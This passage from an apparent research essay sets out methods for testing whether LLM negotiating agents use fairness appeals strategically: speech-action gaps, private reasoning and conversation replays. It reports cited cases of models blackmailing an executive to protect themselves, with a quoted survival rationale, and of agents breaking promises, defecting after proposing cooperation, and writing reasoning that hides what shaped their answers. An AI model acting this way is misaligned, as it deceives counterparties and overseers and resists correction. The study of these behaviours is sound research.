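The closest published test on language models is in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), which assigned a model to different players in the same allocation problem. The models sometimes favoured the player they were assigned and sometimes sacrificed their own share to benefit others. These results concern proposed divisions, though, and there seems to be no published count of which norms an agent invokes during a negotiation as its interests change.

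### Comparing words with actions

A researcher can compare what each appeal commits the agent to with what the agent then offers, accepts or does. An agent that argues for five units each and then orders five has kept to the norm it invoked, but if it orders nine, there is a speech-action gap. For an empathy display, the researcher compares the need the agent claims to understand with the terms it offers.

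The comparison should rely on facts the agent had. A seller's agent may call $70 an equal split only because it doesn't know the buyer's limit, so its promises about its own actions are a better test.

A gap between an agent's words and its action shows that the words didn't govern the action, but not that the agent planned to deceive, since it may have forgotten or misunderstood. Yao and colleagues found broken public commitments in 7 percent of the rounds with the best joint score and in 42 percent of those where the agents ordered more than the supply and scored nothing. In one such round, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking six units of stone and leaving four. Sonnet 4.5 agreed and placed its order. Qwen then announced that it would take all ten and that its partner could focus on "the remaining stone", although this left none. Both scored zero because their combined orders exceeded the supply.

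*From Apology to Action* (2026) reports similar gaps in a game where two models choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In one trial, Claude proposed that both cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated, which looks like exploitation. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so it seems to have confused the options. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also made promises that they kept.

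To separate deceit from error, the researcher can check who benefits. If mistakes are random, about 40 out of 80 gaps should favour the speaker. If 56 do, the share is 70 percent, with a standard error of less than 6 points, so the mistakes aren't random. But forgetting may not be random either. An agent that loses track of its promise will often work out its own best plan from scratch, as the agent that forgot its promise about the wood seems to have done, and such honest lapses would also favour the speaker, at least before the other side's order comes in.

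To check whether an agent broke a promise because it forgot, a researcher can remind it of the promise just before it acts. If the gap between promise and action disappears, forgetting was probably the cause, although the reminder might also make the agent more reluctant to break its word. More information about the other side isn't enough to close the gap. When Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects, the rate of broken commitments fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent of rounds.

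### Comparing the message with private reasoning

The model's private reasoning can provide the most direct evidence of a plan. The researcher labels it separately from the messages, looking for stated aims and for contradictions between the two. For example, the model might reason that "an even split would be about $60" and then send a message that calls $70 an even split. A contradiction is stronger evidence than a stated aim because it shows that the model had produced the honest figure before writing a different one.

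Yao and colleagues saved their models' private reasoning and public messages, and the private reasoning made up 71 to 80 percent of what the models wrote. But they labelled fairness appeals using only the public messages, and no published study seems to report how often a private plan preceded a fairness appeal.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasons that models write down influence what they do. They used a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail, cut each one off at every sentence, and had the model continue from each cut 100 times.

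Some of the models' reasoning included sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences hardly changed the models' decisions, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. They were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one about emailing the executive, affected the decisions more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations.

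The main false positive in reading private reasoning is a stated motive that had little to do with the decision. An agent might write "appeal to his sense of fairness" because people in stories about negotiation think that way, and then produce the same message it would have written anyway.

The reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 points more likely, and for each they found reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gradually copied this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and the more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small steps without appearing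 in any of them. Similarly, a prompt that describes the buyer as lonely could make an agent drift towards sympathy, even if the agent never writes that lonely people pay more.

Developers publish little that would help a researcher judge how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether the written reasoning reflects the actual reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests, but they use different methods. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports the variation described in its title, so a good score in one setting may not carry over to another.

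A written plan is therefore some evidence of instrumental use, and the absence of a plan is much weaker evidence against instrumental use. To test whether a plan affected the appeals, the researcher can follow Macar and colleagues by generating the rest many times from the point just before the plan and checking whether the appeals become rarer when the plan is missing.

### Running the conversation again

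A controlled replay starts from a saved point in a negotiation, changes one thing, and regenerates everything after it. Researchers can't do this with people, so *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025), which studied human conversations about donating to charity, used a model to predict how much people would have given after different messages. When both negotiators are agents, researchers can observe the effect of a change directly.

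Suppose the seller's agent has written "I can do $65. That's fair to both of us." The researcher keeps the price, replaces the second sentence with "I'm around most evenings", and has the buyer's agent reply 200 times to each version. If the buyer's agent accepts 110 times with the appeal and 96 times without it, the appeal seems to raise the acceptance rate by 7 percentage points. The standard error is 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 2,000 replies to each version, the same gap would be more than four standard errors.

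Replacing the labelled move with neutral text is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the message. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the strategic content of a message, the presence of any text, and the apparent sender as separate possible causes. A good replay varies each of them separately.

The most careful published replay study of wording uses the party game Werewolf, in which two of seven players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to vote them out. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one player's messages to be blunter or friendlier while keeping the content. A friendly version might add "let's stick together on this one" to a request to vote for someone. They then replayed the rest of that game day, producing 2,890 politeness replays from 30 games.

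They also replayed each day without rewriting anything, and 16 percent of the other players' votes changed anyway, because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. A researcher who reworded a message and replayed the conversation only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. Compared with the unchanged replays, friendly or blunt wording had no reliable effect on votes. The other players' trust in the speaker moved by 0.62 points on a 10-point scale in the unchanged replays, and no style of politeness added more than 0.01.

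Li, Liu and colleagues also checked whether players with something to hide were more polite. In ordinary games, werewolves used friendly wording in 10 percent of the messages that could carry it, compared with 5 to 9 percent for other roles, and overall politeness didn't differ reliably by role. These agents don't seem to have used politeness as a disguise. They all ran on one DeepSeek model, and Werewolf doesn't involve bargaining, so an appeal to fairness over a price may work differently.

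Wording seems to matter in some negotiations between agents. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent rejected an equal split offered in a message that began "Listen, Agent B, this is how it's going to be," citing the commanding tone and the lack of a justification.

The main cause of false positives in a replay is an edit that changes more than the researcher intended. When two of the Werewolf researchers compared rewrites with the originals, they agreed that the meaning was intact in only 11 of 13 friendly versions and 7 of 10 blunt ones. Edits can also hide a real effect. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had very little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had itself produced in that context could change its decision substantially. The researcher could therefore regenerate the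 seller's message until the agent produces one with the same price and no appeal, instead of writing the replacement by hand.

An agent whose fairness appeal is removed from one message may also make the appeal in the next, and the replay will then underestimate its effect. Looking only at the buyer's first reply avoids this problem but misses slower effects. Discarding the replays where the appeal returns biases the sample towards buyers who accept at once, because they give the agent no reason to repeat it.

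When a labelled move is removed from a negotiation to test its effect, both sides' later messages have to be regenerated. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced one of a model's earlier answers with a neutral placeholder in 977 conversations and regenerated the model's later answers, but kept the user's recorded messages. That works when the user would have written the same messages anyway. But in a negotiation, a buyer might have replied "you call that fair?", which makes no sense once the fairness appeal is gone.

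Other recent replays suggest that the method can detect effects. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), rewriting single messages from people to an AI assistant shifted what the assistant did next in the predicted direction, with four models from three companies. No one seems to have published a replay of a fairness appeal in a price negotiation.

### A combined protocol

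These replays all changed a message to see how others responded, which tests whether the move has an effect. A researcher can also use replays to study why the agent made the move, by changing the agent's circumstances and regenerating its message. The table shows which sense of instrumental use each test addresses.

| Test | What the researcher does | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence analysis | Compares concessions after appeals and after other replies to similar offers | Effect, weakly |
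| Norm switching | Runs matched games in which equality helps or hurts the agent | Training or reasoning |
| Speech-action gap | Compares promises with actions, with and without a reminder | Reasoning, weakly |
| Private reasoning | Looks for plans and contradictions before each appeal | Reasoning |
| Replay without the appeal | Regenerates the other side's reply | Effect |
| Replay without a line of the prompt | Regenerates the agent's message | Instruction |
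| Replay with the model from before its bargaining training | Regenerates the agent's message | Training |
| Replay with new payoffs or a new kind of opponent | Regenerates the agent's message | Reasoning |

The researcher should fix the codebook and write down the predictions before running anything, since an agent's transcripts will always contain some pattern that looks strategic afterwards. The matched games come next because they also supply the transcripts for the sequence analysis and the speech-action comparison. Those results show which appeals are worth replaying. For the last kind of replay, the opponent should be a program with known rules. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such an opponent to test 13 agents in price negotiations. Its private limit and way of responding were hidden from the agents but known to the researchers. A researcher could build one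 version of this opponent that concedes to fairness appeals and another that ignores them.

The results may conflict. If the bicycle seller's agent calls its price fair equally often whichever side it is on and whoever it is bargaining with, but buyers accept more often when it makes this appeal, the appeal is a habit that happens to help the seller. If the agent drops the appeal whenever it has reason to think it won't help, but the appeal has no effect on buyers in the replays, the agent is using it as a tactic, though an ineffective one.

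No published study seems to have applied all five kinds of test to the same agent. Access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since the politeness replays in Werewolf cost about $160. A company that runs a negotiating agent has the prompt and can rerun the agent, but a buyer usually has only one transcript, and only the developer is likely to have the earlier version of the model.

### Can behaviour reveal a purpose?

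A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still deny that it reveals a purpose. A long enough list of habits, none of which refers to a goal, could produce any behaviour in the tests. For example, the agent might habitually mention equality when the principal did less of the work, mention contributions when the principal did more, and leave fairness out when the buyer reads only numbers. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), which replays agents' decisions with some earlier messages deleted, similarly acknowledges that a replay can establish the effect of deleting a message without identifying a unique internal reasoning process.

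The two explanations, however, predict different things in new situations. The list needs another entry for every new situation, whereas "it appeals to fairness when it expects that to help" already covers them. Animal psychologists have long used this difference. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness, away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. It delivered no pellets this time, so they couldn't have learned to press less by getting unpleasant pellets from it. They seem to have been pressing it to get the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing, as if out of habit.

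A similar test pairs the agent with a buyer who lowers his bid by a dollar each time the agent mentions fairness. The prompt must announce this penalty before the agent experiences it. An agent that then stops mentioning fairness may be protecting its payoff, or it may have read the announcement as a request to avoid the subject. To check, the researcher can include the same announcement in games where the agent's payoff doesn't depend on the price. An agent that also stops in those games is probably just complying.

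This reply supports only a limited idea of purpose, in which the agent's choice of words depends on what it expects them to achieve. It doesn't establish that the agent is aware of anything or deserves blame. The sceptic is also right that a single message can't show why the agent sent it. In the invented games about dividing the profit, the agent appealed to equality 60 times in 100 when doing so helped it and 12 times in 100 when it didn't. If it would have made about 12 of those 60 appeals anyway, the other 48 depended on the benefit. Someone who received one of the 60 could therefore only put the odds at about four to one that the agent made the appeal because it helped.
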